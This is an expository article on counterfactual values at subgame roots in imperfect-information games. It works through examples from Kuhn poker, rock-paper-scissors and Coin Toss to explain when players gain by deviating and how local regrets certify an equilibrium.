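# Counterfactual values at the root of a subgame, and how they decide whether a player wants to deviate

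## What is a counterfactual value, and where is the root of a subgame?

In the theory of games with hidden information, a counterfactual value measures what a situation would be worth to a player if that player had tried to reach it, with the other players' strategies and the probabilities of the deal unchanged. The idea comes from computer poker. Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues introduced it in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (2007) as a central part of an algorithm called counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which they used to solve simplified versions of Texas hold'em with up to 10¹² states. Descendants of CFR still dominate the solving of large hidden-information games, according to Li and Huang's *Real-Time Parallel Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2026). Counterfactual values are also useful independently of any algorithm, because they describe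 what one part of a game is worth to a player deciding earlier whether to enter it.

### Trees, information sets and strategies

Game theorists draw a sequential game as a tree. Each node, or state, is one complete history of the actions so far, including chance events such as a deal of cards, and each leaf has a payoff for every player. Chance counts as an extra player, and the rules fix its probabilities. In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's winnings are the other's losses.

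An information set is a set of game states that the player to act cannot tell apart because some information is hidden. In Kuhn poker, a toy game with a three-card deck (jack, queen, king), each of two players receives one private card before a short round of betting. A first player holding the queen cannot tell whether the opponent has the jack or the king, so those two states form an information set. The player must choose each action with the same probability in both states.

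Players have perfect recall if they never forget their own actions or what they knew when they took them. Formally, all the states in a player's information set are reached through the same sequence of that player's earlier information sets and actions.

A behaviour strategy assigns a probability to every available action at each of a player's information sets, and a strategy profile contains one strategy per player. A player's expected utility under a profile is the average of their payoffs at the leaves, weighted by the probability of reaching each leaf. A best response is a strategy that maximises a player's expected utility given the other players' strategies. A Nash equilibrium is a profile in which every strategy is a best response to the others. A two-player zero-sum game can have many equilibria, but each player's expected utility is the same in all of them and is called the value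 of the game for that player.

Exploitability measures how far a strategy falls short of that standard. It is the amount by which a best-responding opponent wins more against the strategy than against an equilibrium strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, with a stake of 1, the strategy "always rock" has exploitability 1, because an opponent can answer with paper every time. The even mixture has exploitability 0. (Some authors apply the word to a whole profile and average over the players.)

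### Two factors in the probability of arriving somewhere

The probability of arriving at a state h, its reach probability, is a product of the probabilities of all the actions on the path to it. For any player i, that product splits in two:

π(h) = π_i(h) · π_-i(h)

The factor π_i(h) comes from player i's own actions, and π_-i(h) comes from everyone else's, including those of chance. Li and Huang treat chance as a separate third factor, which changes only the notation.

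*Time and Space* (Burch, 2017), a doctoral thesis on why hidden information makes games hard, describes a simplified poker hand that makes the split easy to see. Player one receives a jack or a king, each with probability 1/2, and player two always holds the queen. With the king, player one always bets. With the jack, player one either checks and loses 1 chip, or bets as a bluff. Player two sees the bet but not the card, and loses 1 chip by folding. If player two calls, they win 2 chips against a jack and lose 2 against a king.

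At equilibrium, player one bluffs with a third of the jacks. Player one is willing to mix bluffs and checks only if both earn the same amount. A check earns −1, and so does a bluff if player two folds a third of the time: 1/3 · 1 + 2/3 · (−2) = −1.

The reach probability of the state in which player one holds the jack and has bet is 1/2 · 1/3 = 1/6. The factor 1/2 comes from the deal, and 1/3 is player one's own probability of betting with the jack.

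### The definition

The counterfactual value of an information set I for player i keeps the weight π_-i and drops π_i:

v_i(I) = Σ_{h∈I} π_-i(h) · Σ_z π(h,z) · u_i(z)

Here z runs over the leaves that come after h, π(h,z) is the probability of getting from h to z when everyone follows the profile, and u_i(z) is player i's payoff at z. The factor π(h,z) includes player i's own action probabilities from h onward. The formula omits player i's probabilities only for actions before h, as if the player had taken every action needed to reach h with probability 1.

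For an action a at I, the definition is the same except that play continues from the state h·a, which is h followed by a:

v_i(I,a) = Σ_{h∈I} π_-i(h) · Σ_z π(h·a,z) · u_i(z)

The value v_i(I) is then the average of the v_i(I,a), weighted by the probabilities with which player i chooses each action at I.

Ordinary expected utility uses both factors. Under perfect recall, π_i(h) is the same number for every state in I, so it comes outside the sum, and the contribution of I to player i's expected utility is simply

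u_i(I) = π_i(I) · v_i(I)

In Burch's example, a bluff with the jack earns −1 on average once player one has made it. Its counterfactual value is 1/2 · (−1) = −1/2, and its contribution to player one's expected utility is 1/3 · (−1/2) = −1/6. If player one stops bluffing while player two still folds a third of the time, the contribution drops to zero because player one never makes the bet, but the counterfactual value is still −1/2. Counterfactual value is useful because an action that a player never takes contributes nothing to expected utility, however good or bad it would have been, so the player can't use expected utility to decide whether to start taking it.

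For example, when player two faces a bet, the information set contains two states. The state where player one holds the jack has weight π_-2 = 1/6, and the state where player one holds the king has weight 1/2. Folding is worth −1/6 − 1/2 = −2/3, and calling is worth 2 · 1/6 − 2 · 1/2 = −2/3. Because the two values are equal, player two is willing to mix between folding and calling.

### Two conventions under one name

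The literature uses "counterfactual value" for two slightly different quantities. Zinkevich and colleagues divided the sum by π_-i(I), the total of π_-i(h) over the states in I. The result is a conditional average, the value player i can expect given that play has reached I, if i played to get there. Player two's −2/3 when facing a bet becomes −2/3 ÷ 2/3 = −1, or one chip lost per bet faced. To compute regrets (how much better another action would have done), they multiplied by π_-i(I) again, so the division made no difference to their algorithm.

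Both conventions are in use. Burch leaves the sum undivided, as do Li and Huang. *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) divides it by π_-i(I), as does a later paper by the same three researchers, *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (2026). Within a single information set, the choice doesn't change the order of player i's options, because player i has no influence over π_-i(I) and dividing by it rescales the values of all the options there by the same positive number.

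Dividing by π_-i(I) does matter when values are added across information sets. The undivided v_i(I,a) equals the sum of v_i over the information sets that player i may reach next, plus the weighted payoffs of any leaves reached before then. In Burch's hand, player one's undivided equilibrium values are −1/2 with the jack and 5/6 with the king, and their sum is 1/3, the value of the game. The divided values, −1 and 5/3, add up to 2/3, so they must be weighted by the probabilities of the deal to give the value of the game. Division also needs a special rule where π_-i(I) is zero; Kubíček and colleagues set the value to 0 there. From here on, "counterfactual value" and v_i(I) mean the undivided sum unless the text says otherwise.

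A counterfactual best response is a best response that also maximises counterfactual value at information sets the player's own strategy never reaches. An ordinary best response can choose badly at those information sets without losing expected utility. In Kuhn poker, for example, a first player who always bets never faces the decision that can follow a check, so any plan for that decision leaves the player's expected utility unchanged. As Burch, Johanson and Bowling (2013) point out in *Solving Imperfect Information Games Using Decomposition*, the usual way of computing a best response automatically produces a counterfactual best response, because it works backwards from the leaves and picks the most valuable action at every information set.

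### Why a subgame starts from a set of states

In chess, any position and everything that can follow from it form a subgame. Its root is a single state, and the value of that state under best play is all a player needs to know about the subgame when deciding how to play earlier. Analysing the subgame doesn't require knowing how the players reached it. The states before the chosen subgames form the trunk.

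This does not work when information is hidden. Kuhn poker, for example, has six possible deals. With player one's card written first, they are J/Q, J/K, Q/J, Q/K, K/J and K/Q. Suppose an analyst treats each deal as a separate subgame and concludes that player one should bet at Q/J and check at Q/K. Player one cannot follow that advice, because they see only their queen in both deals and have to play the same way in both. Burch therefore requires a subgame that contains one state of an information set to contain every state in that set.

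A subgame that contains J/Q must also contain J/K, because player one sees a jack in both. It must then contain Q/K, because player two, on acting later, sees a king in both. The same reasoning adds Q/J through player one, K/J through player two, and K/Q through player one. If the trunk consists only of the moment before the deal, all six deals therefore belong to a single subgame.

In a game with hidden information, a subgame is a set of states that includes, for each state in it, every state that comes after it and every state that some player cannot tell apart from it. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2017) defines a subgame this way and identifies the earliest reachable states in the set, which are the root. With perfect information, every information set holds one state, so the second condition adds nothing and the definition is the same as the one for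 chess.

A game can still split into several subgames because players see some of the same events. In Kuhn poker, both players see whether player one checked or bet. If the trunk includes player one's opening decision, two subgames follow it, one after a check and one after a bet, and each has six root states, one for every deal. In practice, a subgame usually consists of all the states that share the same public history, and researchers often define it that way.

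The two definitions agree in ordinary poker, but they can give different subgames in other games. In *Search in Imperfect Information Games*, Schmid (2021) constructs a poker game in which the only possible deals are A/A, K/A, K/K and Q/Q. A player who sees the queen knows that the opponent has the queen too, and knows that the opponent knows it, so Q/Q could be the root of a subgame by itself. The other three deals must stay together. But no public information separates the four deals, so a definition by public history puts them all in one root. This larger set is still closed, so it is still a legitimate subgame, though bigger than it needs to be.

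### The root as each player sees it

In the classical definition, an information set belongs to the player whose turn it is. At the root of a subgame, we also need information sets for the player who is not acting. Take the Kuhn poker subgame that begins after player one bets. Player two acts next, and player two's information sets group the six root states into three pairs by player two's card. Player one also knows a card, and grouping the states by that card gives three different pairs: J/Q with J/K, Q/J with Q/K, and K/J with K/Q. Without this second grouping, we can't define the subgame's value to player one when holding the jack, which is the value that bears on whether player one should have bet the jack.

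Burch and colleagues define the missing partition using augmented information sets. Two states are in the same augmented information set for a player if that player passed through the same sequence of their own information sets and took the same actions on the way to both. After the bet, player one's past is "held a jack, bet", "held a queen, bet" or "held a king, bet", which gives the three pairs.

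Their definition of a subgame also requires closure under these augmented sets, and they give an example of why this is necessary. Player one acts at two states, s and t, and can tell them apart. Player two cannot distinguish the states before s and t but can distinguish the ones after. If closure were required only under the acting player's information sets, a subgame could include s and leave out t, and player two would not know at that point whether play had entered the subgame.

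The reconstruction from past decisions is slightly coarse, because it can group together states that a player can tell apart. Just after the deal in Kuhn poker, player two has not acted yet and so has no past information sets, and the rule puts all six deals into one group even though player two has seen a card. *Rethinking Formal Models of Partially Observable Multiagent Decision Making* (Kovařík, Schmid and colleagues, 2019) attributes this problem to the classical game tree, which doesn't record what players know outside their own turns, and shows that the missing information cannot always be recovered afterwards. It proposes recording each player's observations from the start. *Value Functions for Depth-Limited Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (Kovařík, Seitz and colleagues, 2019) keeps the tree and gives every player information sets at every state. The coarse grouping probably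 does no harm when judging earlier choices, since a player who has not made a choice yet could not have steered towards some of the states and away from others. The finer grouping is easier to think with, so in what follows, a root information set is a group of states at the start of a subgame that a given player cannot distinguish, whether or not that player acts there.

A player's range is the list of that player's reach probabilities π_i, one for each root information set. In Texas hold'em before any public cards appear, a player can hold 1,326 pairs of cards, so the player's range and list of root values each have 1,326 entries.

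### Rock-paper-scissors with a hidden first move

Rock-paper-scissors is a small game in which these ideas matter. The players normally move at the same time. To draw the game as a tree, we have player one choose first and keep the choice hidden, and then player two chooses. The game is strategically the same, because player two still doesn't know what player one chose.

The states after player one's move are R, P and S. Player two cannot tell them apart, so they form one information set, {R, P, S}. Burch and colleagues split the game just above this set. The trunk contains the initial state, where player one chooses. The single subgame contains R, P and S and the nine leaves below them. At the subgame's root, player two has one information set. Player one has three, {R}, {P} and {S}, because they know which move they made, although they have no further action to take.

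This subgame can't be solved by itself because it has three starting points and no probabilities for them. In Burch's illustration, rock is worth −1 to player two if player one always plays paper, and +1 if player one always plays scissors. The trunk strategy supplies the missing probabilities. Suppose player one plays rock with probability 0.4 and paper and scissors with probability 0.3 each, one of the cases Schmid works through. Player two then does best with paper and earns 0.4 · 1 + 0.3 · 0 + 0.3 · (−1) = 0.1. Against paper, player one's root values are −1 for rock, 0 for paper and 1 for scissors. Weighting them by player one's range gives −0.4 + 0 + 0.3 = −0.1, which is player one's expected utility.

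This subgame has a list of values for player one, unlike a subgame of chess, which has one root state and one value. The average, −0.1, doesn't show how much the values in the list differ.

At the equilibrium of the whole game both players choose rock, paper and scissors with probability 1/3 each. To compute player one's root values, start with the weights. Nobody except player one has acted before the root, so π_-1 is 1 at all three states, and for player one the divided and undivided conventions happen to agree here. What remains is player one's average payoff after each move:

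| Player one's hidden move | Payoff against rock | Payoff against paper | Payoff against scissors | Root value when player two mixes evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 | (0 − 1 + 1)/3 = 0 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 | (1 + 0 − 1)/3 = 0 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 | (−1 + 1 + 0)/3 = 0 |

All three root values are 0. They depend only on player two's probabilities, so if player one stopped playing paper while player two kept mixing evenly, v_1({P}) would still be 0, even though play would never reach {P}. If player two chose rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s, the values would be s − p for rock, r − s for paper and p − r for scissors. Player one would have a reason to switch to any move whose value was higher than the others.

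## Why do the values at the root decide whether a player wants to switch actions?

From a player's point of view, changing their trunk strategy affects a subgame only by changing how often they reach each of its root information sets. If everything else stays fixed, the player's expected utility is a sum of the root values weighted by the player's own reach probabilities. The root values therefore give the gain or loss from any change in the trunk.

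### Splitting a payoff at the root

Take a player i and hold three things fixed: the opponent's strategy, the probabilities of chance, and player i's own strategy inside the subgames. Only player i's trunk strategy may vary. Player i's expected utility is a sum over all the leaves z of the game:

u_i = Σ_z π(z) · u_i(z)

Some leaves end the game in the trunk, before any subgame begins. Every other leaf lies below exactly one of player i's root information sets. As with any information set under perfect recall, the leaves below a root information set I contribute π_i(I) · v_i(I) in total. Adding up over the whole game gives

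u_i = T_i + Σ_I π_i(I) · v_i(I)

Here I runs over player i's root information sets, and T_i, the contribution of the trunk leaves, is the sum of π_i(z) · π_-i(z) · u_i(z) over those leaves z. Burch and colleagues split the payoff the same way in their proofs about replacing part of a strategy.

Player i's trunk strategy affects the right-hand side only through the reach probabilities π_i. The values v_i(I) depend on the opponent, chance and play below the root, all of which we fixed. So the utility is linear in player i's reach probabilities. The coefficient of π_i(I) is v_i(I), the rate at which utility changes as player i reaches I more often. A trunk leaf z works like a very small subgame, with coefficient π_-i(z) · u_i(z).

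We can check the identity on Burch's simplified poker hand, with the deal and player one's decision as the trunk. Let b be the probability that player one bets with the jack. Checking the jack leads to a trunk leaf with coefficient 1/2 · (−1) = −1/2. The equilibrium root values after a bet are −1/2 with the jack and 5/6 with the king, and player one always bets the king. The identity gives

u_1 = (1 − b) · (−1/2) + b · (−1/2) + 5/6 = 1/3

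for every b, so player one has nothing to gain by bluffing more or less often.

The payoff is linear in reach probabilities but usually not in action probabilities. Suppose a player must choose "continue" twice to reach a root information set worth 1, and quitting gives 0. If the player continues with probability p the first time and q the second, the reach probability is pq, and the payoff equals it. Starting from p = q = 1/2, raising either one to 1 adds 1/4 to the payoff, but raising both adds 3/4, which is more than the sum of the separate gains.

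For this reason, game theorists often describe a strategy by a realization plan, which lists the probabilities of a player's own sequences of actions. *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (2026) defines these plans for games with any number of players and notes that a player's expected utility is linear in that player's own plan when the others' plans are fixed. In a realization plan, the empty sequence has probability 1, and at each information set the probabilities of the sequences that continue from it must add up to the probability of the sequence that led there. A player can therefore move probability from one action to another at the same information set, which leaves the total there unchanged.

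If player i changes from a trunk strategy with reach probabilities π_i to one with reach probabilities π′_i, the gain is

u′_i − u_i = (T′_i − T_i) + Σ_I [π′_i(I) − π_i(I)] · v_i(I)

Nobody has to recompute anything below the root to evaluate this.

A player who is free to change trunk strategy may also be free to play differently after entering a subgame. Then the coefficient of π_i(I) should be the highest counterfactual value player i can get from I, which is the value under a counterfactual best response. Player i can maximise each of these values separately because, under perfect recall, each of their later decisions follows from only one root information set. In rock-paper-scissors this makes no difference, since player one has no decision left after the root.

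### When the second player always plays rock

Suppose player two replaces the even mixture with "always rock". Player one's root values were all 0. They become 0 for rock, 1 for paper and −1 for scissors. Burch and colleagues use this example to show how a player can turn a higher "what-if" value into a higher expected utility. There are no trunk leaves here, so player one's utility is

u_1 = π_1(R) · 0 + π_1(P) · 1 + π_1(S) · (−1)

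If player one still mixes evenly, this is 0 + 1/3 − 1/3 = 0. If player one switches to always playing paper, the probability of paper rises by 2/3 and the other two fall by 1/3 each, so the gain is 2/3 · 1 − 1/3 · 0 − 1/3 · (−1) = 1. A smaller switch gains proportionally less. For example, moving a tenth of the probability from scissors to paper gains 0.1 · [1 − (−1)] = 0.2.

Player one can't detect this from the payoff under current play. It was 0 when player two mixed evenly and it is still 0 now, because the gain on paper and the loss on scissors have equal weights and cancel. An evenly mixing player one averages 0 against any opponent, because the three root values always add up to 0 (they are s − p for rock, r − s for paper and p − r for scissors, where r, p and s are player two's probabilities of playing rock, paper and scissors). Even after a long match, player one could not tell from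 the running score that paper wins every round against this opponent.

Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015), in *Endgame Solving in Large Imperfect-Information Games*, use the rock-paper-scissors example to show how solving the end of a game separately can go wrong. They fix player one's even mixture in the trunk and look for an equilibrium of the subgame. Every strategy for player two is then an equilibrium strategy, since each one earns 0, so the program may return "always rock". Rock-paper-scissors has only one equilibrium and, split this way, only one subgame, so the error can't come from combining pieces of different equilibria. The strategy fails because the calculation held player one's hidden move to the even mixture, when player one can in fact change it.

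Ganzfried and Sandholm also ask how much an accurate solution of the subgame guarantees about the full game. In rock-paper-scissors it guarantees nothing, because even an exact solution may have exploitability 1, the worst possible in that game. They contrast this with a game in which player one first picks one of several smaller games and both players then play it. There, a subgame strategy within δ of equilibrium is also within δ of equilibrium in the full game. The results differ because each smaller game starts from a single state, so player one has only one root value in it, with no second value to cancel an increase in the first.

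The same kind of cancellation occurs in Burch's poker hand. Suppose player one bluffs with a third of the jacks, as at equilibrium, but player two folds to every bet. Both root values are then 1/2, and player one's utility is 2/3 · (−1/2) + 1/3 · 1/2 + 1/2 = 1/3, the value of the game. But player one would earn 1 by bluffing with every jack. If player two instead calls every bet, the root values are −1 with the jack and 1 with the king. Player one's utility is again 1/3, but would rise to 1/2 if player one stopped bluffing. At player one's equilibrium bluffing rate, the average result is the same however player two mixes folding and calling, so the mixture matters only if player one can change that rate in response.

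### Comparing actions at one information set

In rock-paper-scissors, a player who sees unequal root values should switch to the action with the highest value, because all three root information sets follow from a single decision. This rule doesn't apply to every list of root values. At the equilibrium of Burch's hand, betting is worth −1/2 with the jack and 5/6 with the king, but player one can't act on the difference because chance deals the card. The constraints on a realization plan require player one's probabilities of betting and checking to add up to 1 for each card separately, so no change of strategy can move probability from one card to the other.

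The useful comparison is between two actions at the same trunk information set. Let J be such a set. If player i had been choosing action b there and switches to action a, leaving everything else alone, the gain is

π_i(J) · [v_i(J,a) − v_i(J,b)]

With the jack, betting and checking are both worth −1/2 to player one, so switching gains nothing, no matter how much more a king would be worth.

An action can lead to more than one root information set, because chance or the opponent may act before the subgame begins. The player then compares actions by the sum of their root values. Suppose a poker player is considering a bet, after which the dealer will turn up a public card. The root after a harmless card is worth 0.4 to the player and the root after a dangerous card is worth −0.3, with the probabilities of the cards already included in both numbers. The player can't choose the card, so betting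 is worth the sum, 0.1. The player therefore prefers betting to a check worth 0.05, even though one of the roots has a negative value.

If the player acts again before the subgame, we work backwards, as in the usual best-response calculation, and give each later trunk information set the value of its best action. If we do this for both players, the comparison tests whether a whole profile is an equilibrium.

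The factor π_i(J) in the formula accounts for trunk decisions that the player's own strategy avoids. If player i never goes to J, switching actions at J alone gains nothing. To gain from the switch, player i would also have to change the earlier action that leads away from J, and the value of that change depends on the best value available at J.

### The Coin Toss game

Brown and Sandholm, in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, use a small guessing game to show how a decision in the trunk depends on both the subgame and the alternatives to it. Chance flips a fair coin and only player one sees how it lands. Player one can sell the coin or play on. Heads is lucky and sells for 0.5. Tails is unlucky and sells for −0.5, meaning that player one has to pay to get rid of it. If player one plays on, player two guesses how the coin landed. Player one loses 1 if the guess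 is right and wins 1 if it is wrong. (Player two may also forfeit in the original game, but should never do so, and we can ignore that option.)

The trunk contains the coin flip and player one's decision to sell or play on, and we can treat a sale as a trunk leaf. The subgame begins when player one plays on. At its root, player one has two information sets, one for each side of the coin. Player two has only one because they can't tell the two states apart.

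Let h be the probability that player two guesses heads. If the coin landed heads, player one's payoff from playing on is −1 with probability h and 1 with probability 1 − h, an average of 1 − 2h. If it landed tails, the average is 2h − 1. These are divided values, which can be compared directly with the selling prices. The undivided values are half as large.

The two averages always add up to zero, so whenever player two makes playing on less attractive with one side of the coin, it becomes more attractive with the other by the same amount.

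Player one can profit even when the root values are equal. At h = 1/2, the obvious guess, playing on is worth 0 with either side. Player one can then sell heads for 0.5 and play on with tails for 0, which earns 1/2 · 0.5 + 1/2 · 0 = 1/4 on average. Selling both sides or playing on with both would average 0, so the gain comes from choosing according to the coin.

Selling must be worth as much as playing on for each side of the coin, or player one will have a reason to choose one action with heads and the other with tails. This requires 1 − 2h = 0.5 with heads and 2h − 1 = −0.5 with tails, and both equations give h = 1/4. The root values are then 0.5 with heads and −0.5 with tails. These are far from equal, but each matches the selling price for that side, so player one can't gain by switching actions.

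To see that no other h works, write p_H and p_T for the probabilities that player one plays on with heads and with tails. Putting the values into the identity and simplifying gives

u_1 = (p_T − p_H) · (h − 1/4)

If h is above 1/4, player one should play on with tails and sell heads. If h is below 1/4, player one should do the reverse. Either way the best possible payoff is the distance between h and 1/4:

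| Probability of guessing heads | Playing on with heads (selling pays 0.5) | Playing on with tails (selling pays −0.5) | Player one's best strategy | Player one's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −1 | Play on with heads, sell tails | 1/4 |
| 1/4 | 0.5 | −0.5 | Any | 0 |
| 1/2 | 0 | 0 | Sell heads, play on with tails | 1/4 |
| 5/8 | −0.25 | 0.25 | Sell heads, play on with tails | 3/8 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | Sell heads, play on with tails | 3/4 |

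Current play can also hide a bad guess here. If player one plays on equally often with heads and tails, p_T − p_H in the formula is zero, so the payoff is 0 whatever player two does.

Brown and Sandholm then swap the selling prices, so that heads sells for −0.5 and tails for 0.5. The guessing subgame doesn't change, so playing on is still worth 1 − 2h with heads and 2h − 1 with tails. But these values now have to match the new selling prices, which they do only at h = 3/4. If player two kept guessing heads a quarter of the time, player one would play on with heads for 0.5 and sell tails for 0.5, earning 1/2 on average. So player two can't work out how to guess by studying the guessing subgame alone.

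### Slack from outside options

A player's other options also determine how far a root value can rise before the player wants to switch. At h = 1/2, playing on with heads is worth 0, but player one can sell for 0.5. The value of playing on could rise by up to 0.5 without giving a player one who already sells heads a reason to switch. This difference between an action's value and the value of the best alternative is its slack. Brown and Sandholm call it a gift, because an opponent who takes the worse action gives away that amount.

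Player two can use the slack. Moving from h = 1/2 to h = 1/4 raises the value of playing on with heads from 0 to 0.5, which doesn't hurt player two because player one can already get 0.5 by selling. It also lowers the value of playing on with tails, which player one was relying on, from 0 to −0.5. Player one's best payoff therefore falls from 1/4 to 0. If player two goes further and never guesses heads, playing on with heads is worth 1, more than the 0.5 from selling, so player one switches to it and earns 1/4 again.

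Lowering a root value can be just as ineffective. At h = 5/8, playing on with heads is worth −0.25 to player one, down from 0 at h = 1/2. This doesn't hurt player one, who can sell the coin for 0.5 in either case. Playing on with tails is now worth 0.25, which raises player one's best payoff from 1/4 to 3/8. Burch likewise notes that when improving a strategy in a subgame, reducing the opponent's value at a root information set doesn't help if a best-responding opponent would already avoid that set.

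Coin Toss has only one safe guess because the selling prices add up to zero, as do the values of playing on. If tails sold for 0 instead of −0.5, player one would gain nothing by playing on instead of selling as long as 1 − 2h is at most 0.5 and 2h − 1 is at most 0, which holds for every h from 1/4 to 1/2. Over that range, the value of playing on falls from 0.5 to 0 with heads and rises from −0.5 to 0 with tails, but player one's best payoff is 1/4 throughout.

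Slack can add up along the path to a subgame. Suppose the action leading to a root information set is worth 0.2 less than the best alternative at that decision, and the action leading to that decision is worth 0.3 less than the best alternative at the player's previous one, both in undivided values. The root value can rise by 0.2 before the later action becomes as good as its alternative, and by a further 0.3 before the player has any reason to play towards the later decision, so the total slack is 0.5.

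When one action leads to several subgames, they share its slack. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with a version of Coin Toss in which playing on leads, with equal probability, to one of two identical guessing subgames, and both players see which one. Player two starts by guessing heads and tails equally often in both, so playing on with heads is worth 0, while selling is worth 0.5. If player two switches to always guessing tails in the first subgame only, player one wins 1 there with heads. Playing on is then worth 1/2 · 1 + 1/2 · 0 = 0.5 with heads and −0.5 with tails, the same as selling in each case, so player one cannot gain by switching actions. If player two also switches to always guessing tails in the second subgame, playing on with heads is worth 1, and player one should do that instead of selling. Together, the two changes raise the value of playing on with heads by 1, twice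 the available slack of 0.5.

The value of the alternatives can change too. In the full version of Coin Toss, selling leads to another subgame, where player one expects to earn 0.5 with heads. If player two learns to play that subgame better and this expected payoff drops to 0.25, the slack at h = 1/2 also drops from 0.5 to 0.25. A method that uses slack in one subgame therefore has to account for how player two might play differently in the others.

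## How do counterfactual values certify an equilibrium?

Trying every alternative strategy is an impractical way to prove that a profile is an equilibrium, even in fairly small games. Burch points out that a player with 30 two-way decisions has about a billion plans. Counterfactual values reduce the check for that player to 30 comparisons, one at each information set.

### The local test

Suppose player i switches to the best action at an information set I and carries on with the existing strategy afterwards. The counterfactual value that this adds is player i's local gain at I:

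g_i(I) = max_a v_i(I,a) − v_i(I)

The local gain can't be negative, because v_i(I) is an average of the values v_i(I,a). It is zero when every action that player i uses at I has the highest value there. Zinkevich and colleagues call the same quantity immediate counterfactual regret.

If player i's local gain is zero at each of i's information sets, then i's strategy is both a best response and a counterfactual best response to the opponent's strategy.

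This is a little surprising, because each local gain measures the effect of changing one decision, while a deviating player can change many at once. An action might look poor at I only because player i's existing strategy is bad after it. The proof handles this by working backwards from the end of the game.

Let v*_i(I) be the highest counterfactual value that player i can get from I using any strategy from there on, and let v*_i(I,a) be the highest value after action a. Once player i has taken a, either the game ends before i acts again or i arrives at another information set I′. Write r_i(I,a) for the payoffs in the first case, each weighted by the π_-i of its leaf. Then

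v*_i(I,a) = r_i(I,a) + Σ_{I′} v*_i(I′)

v*_i(I) = max_a v*_i(I,a)

Burch gives the same recursion with the term r_i left implicit. Perfect recall lets player i maximise each value in the sum separately.

At player i's last decisions, which have no further information sets after them, v_i(I,a) and v*_i(I,a) both equal r_i(I,a), so a strategy with zero local gain gets the highest possible value, v*_i(I). The same is true one decision earlier, at an information set I whose successors all have zero local gain. Player i's strategy already gets the highest value at every successor, so v_i(I,a) equals v*_i(I,a) for every action a. Zero local gain at I then means that player i chooses only actions with the highest v*_i(I,a), so v_i(I) = v*_i(I).

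Repeating the step takes us to the start of the game, where counterfactual value and expected utility are the same thing because player i has not yet made any choices. No other strategy can therefore earn more. (If player i doesn't move first, we can add an opening information set with a single action, as Zinkevich and colleagues do.)

If both players pass the test, each strategy is a best response to the other, and the profile is an equilibrium. Burch's simplified poker hand, for example, has only two real decisions. Betting and checking are equally valuable for player one with the jack, and folding and calling are equally valuable for player two facing a bet. Those two comparisons prove that bluffing with a third of the jacks and folding to a third of the bets is an equilibrium.

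Both players must pass for their strategies to form an equilibrium. Suppose that in rock-paper-scissors player one always plays paper and player two always plays rock. Player one passes because paper is the best answer to rock, but "always paper" is not an equilibrium strategy. Player two fails with a local gain of 2, since rock earns −1 and scissors would earn 1.

### Decisions that a player's own strategy avoids

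The test would not work with expected utility in place of counterfactual value. One example is In or Out, a single-player game that *Hindsight and Sequential Rationality of Correlated Play* (Morrill, Sarfati and colleagues, 2020) takes from earlier work by von Stengel and Forges. The player chooses In or Out and, after choosing In, chooses again. Choosing Out at either point ends the game with a payoff of 0, and choosing In twice earns 1.

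Suppose the player plans to choose Out both times. Changing either decision alone leaves the payoff at 0, but changing both raises it to 1. The local test detects the mistake at the second decision, where the counterfactual value is 1 for In and 0 for Out.

A best response can have positive local gains, so the converse of the test is false. Suppose we raise the payoff for choosing Out immediately from 0 to 2. The plan "Out, Out" is now a best response, but the local gain at the second decision is still 1.

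As Schmid notes, this can happen only at information sets that the player's own strategy never reaches. If player i reaches I with positive probability, switching to the best action there raises i's expected utility by π_i(I) · g_i(I), so a best response must have zero local gain at I. A positive local gain at I therefore disproves an equilibrium if and only if π_i(I) is positive.

We can repair any equilibrium so that it passes the test at every information set. Working backwards from the end of the game, each player switches to the action with the highest counterfactual value at every information set that their own strategy never reaches. Burch and colleagues recommend this step when the method that produced a strategy has left those decisions arbitrary. The repair doesn't change either player's expected utility. It also doesn't change the opponent's counterfactual values, because those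 are weighted by the repairing player's reach probability, which is zero at every leaf affected. Both players can therefore repair their strategies without undoing each other's repairs.

### Adding up the local gains

Programs that solve large games usually produce approximate equilibria, with small positive local gains in many places. Zinkevich and colleagues proved a bound on how much these can matter. The most that player i can gain by changing strategy, with the opponent's strategy fixed, is at most the sum of i's local gains:

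max u′_i − u_i ≤ Σ_I g_i(I)

Here u_i is player i's current expected utility, u′_i is the expected utility after a change of strategy, and the maximum is over all possible changes.

Their proof works backwards through the game, but working forwards shows more clearly where the bound is loose. Let σ_i(I,a) be the probability with which player i chooses a at I, and suppose i replaces σ_i with a new strategy σ′_i, one information set at a time, starting with the earliest. By the time i makes the change at I, i already follows the new strategy before I, and so arrives there with the new reach probability π′_i(I). After I, player i still follows the old strategy, so the actions at I still have their old values. Adding up the effects of all the changes gives

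u′_i − u_i = Σ_I π′_i(I) · [Σ_a σ′_i(I,a) · v_i(I,a) − v_i(I)]

Each bracket is at most g_i(I) and each reach probability is at most 1, which proves the bound.

The bound is loose in the following example, which uses a game that Morrill and colleagues credit to Revan MacQueen. Player one can stop and receive 1, or continue. If player one continues, player two publicly chooses left or right, and player one then chooses between losing 2 and winning 2. Player two's choice doesn't affect the payoffs, but player one has a different information set after each choice. Suppose player two chooses each side half the time, and player one stops but would choose to lose 2 at either later decision.

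The local gain at the first decision is 0, because stopping is worth 1 and continuing is worth −2 under the existing plan. At each later decision, winning is worth 1/2 · 2 = 1 and losing is worth −1, so the local gain is 2. The local gains sum to 4, which is the bound. Player one's best strategy is to continue and win at both later decisions, which earns 2 instead of 1, a gain of 1. The exact formula also gives (−2 − 1) + 2 + 2 = 1. The bound is too high because it counts the first decision as 0 instead of −3.

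MacQueen's game also shows why the test has to cover every information set. If player one continues but corrects only one of the two later decisions, the average payoff is 0, less than the 1 from stopping. Player one gains only by correcting both. The original version of the paper by Morrill and colleagues wrongly claimed that if a player can't gain by changing decisions along a single path from the start of the game, the player can't gain by switching to any fixed strategy. The corrected version requires a check from every information set. *Efficient Deviation Types and Learning for Hindsight Rationality in Extensive-Form Games* (Morrill, D'Orazio and colleagues, 2021) extends the corrected result to a much wider range of deviations.

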